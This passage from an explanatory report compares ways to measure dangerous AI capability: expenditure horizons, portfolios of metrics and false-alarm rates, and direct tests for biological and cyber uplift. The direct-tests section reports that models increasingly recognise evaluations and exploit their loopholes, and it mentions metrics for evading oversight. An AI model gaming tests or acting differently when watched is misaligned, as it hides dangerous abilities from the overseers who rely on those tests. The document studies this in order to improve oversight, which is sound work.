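Small changes in how well an AI uses money can greatly alter this horizon. If the AI gained 8 points per doubling instead of 5, AI and human scores would be equal only after ten doublings, at $102,400, a horizon 64 times as long. METR's review warns of this instability when the two curves have similar slopes. The horizon also has no finite value once AI outperforms people at every budget, so it would stop working as a measure at that point. A metric that compares the cost of achieving the same score would still work.

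Cheaper models also lengthen the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 performs about as well as its predecessor with 26% fewer steps. If costs fell in proportion, the horizon in the example would rise from $1,600 to about $2,160. The Decoder notes that METR's measurements did not include Opus 5.

### One metric, several, or direct tests

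The main argument for a single shared metric is that companies and governments can agree on it and the public can follow it. Pachocki's proposal to base limits on loss has this advantage. With only one metric, a company also cannot divert attention from a bad result by pointing to a better one elsewhere. The high correlation between the Epoch index and forecasting skill is evidence that one number can summarise much of what models can do. But the weaker correlations with other skills suggest that a single metric would miss some dangers, and limiting it encourages developers to make progress that the metric does not measure.

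A combination of metrics can reveal a change that one index misses. Kaplan wants to combine overall capability with measures of evading oversight and speeding up research. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) tracks how much its staff use AI agents, what the agents cost relative to human labour, how researchers spend their time, how much code they change, how many experiments they run, and the company's own version of the Epoch index. OpenAI cautioned in September that overall progress would probably be slower than such figures suggest, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

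It is hard to decide when a portfolio of metrics should give a warning. Suppose it has five independent metrics, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year and an 80% chance of detecting a real danger. If one metric is enough to trigger a warning, the chance of a false alarm is 41% a year. If all five are required, the chance of detecting a real danger falls to 33%. Metrics that rely on the same tests are not independent, so they would give fewer false alarms under the first rule but would also tend to miss the same dangers. Whoever runs the portfolio has to choose the rule in advance, because otherwise a company can emphasise whichever metric has not moved.

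Measuring danger directly avoids having to infer it from a general capability score. Developers test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a realistic network, and researchers look for real-world effects, such as completed jobs or successful attacks. Companies have already acted on test results without needing to know how far their models were from a dangerous level of general capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

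Direct tests can also fail. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Outsiders may also be unable to examine the evidence, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show. Counts of real attacks are harder to game, but they rise only after someone has been harmed.

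A direct test gives little lead time if it detects only the finished ability. Testers can get an earlier warning by breaking the dangerous ability into steps and recording when models manage each one. For a network attack, the steps might be finding a flaw, exploiting it, moving to other machines and remaining undetected. These dates don't depend on the spacing of any scale, but the last step may prove much harder than the others, so the earlier dates don't determine when models will manage it.

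For cyberattacks, the best available metric is probably a series of such tests at the budget a serious attacker would have, with the time horizon as a general guide to how long a project AI can sustain. For automated research, records of unaided work inside AI companies are more informative than a benchmark index, provided outside evaluators can check them. None of the six general metrics is a good guide to whether AI can help someone make a pathogen, because a model might be excellent at long software projects but lack one piece of practical laboratory knowledge, or have that knowledge but be mediocre at everything else.
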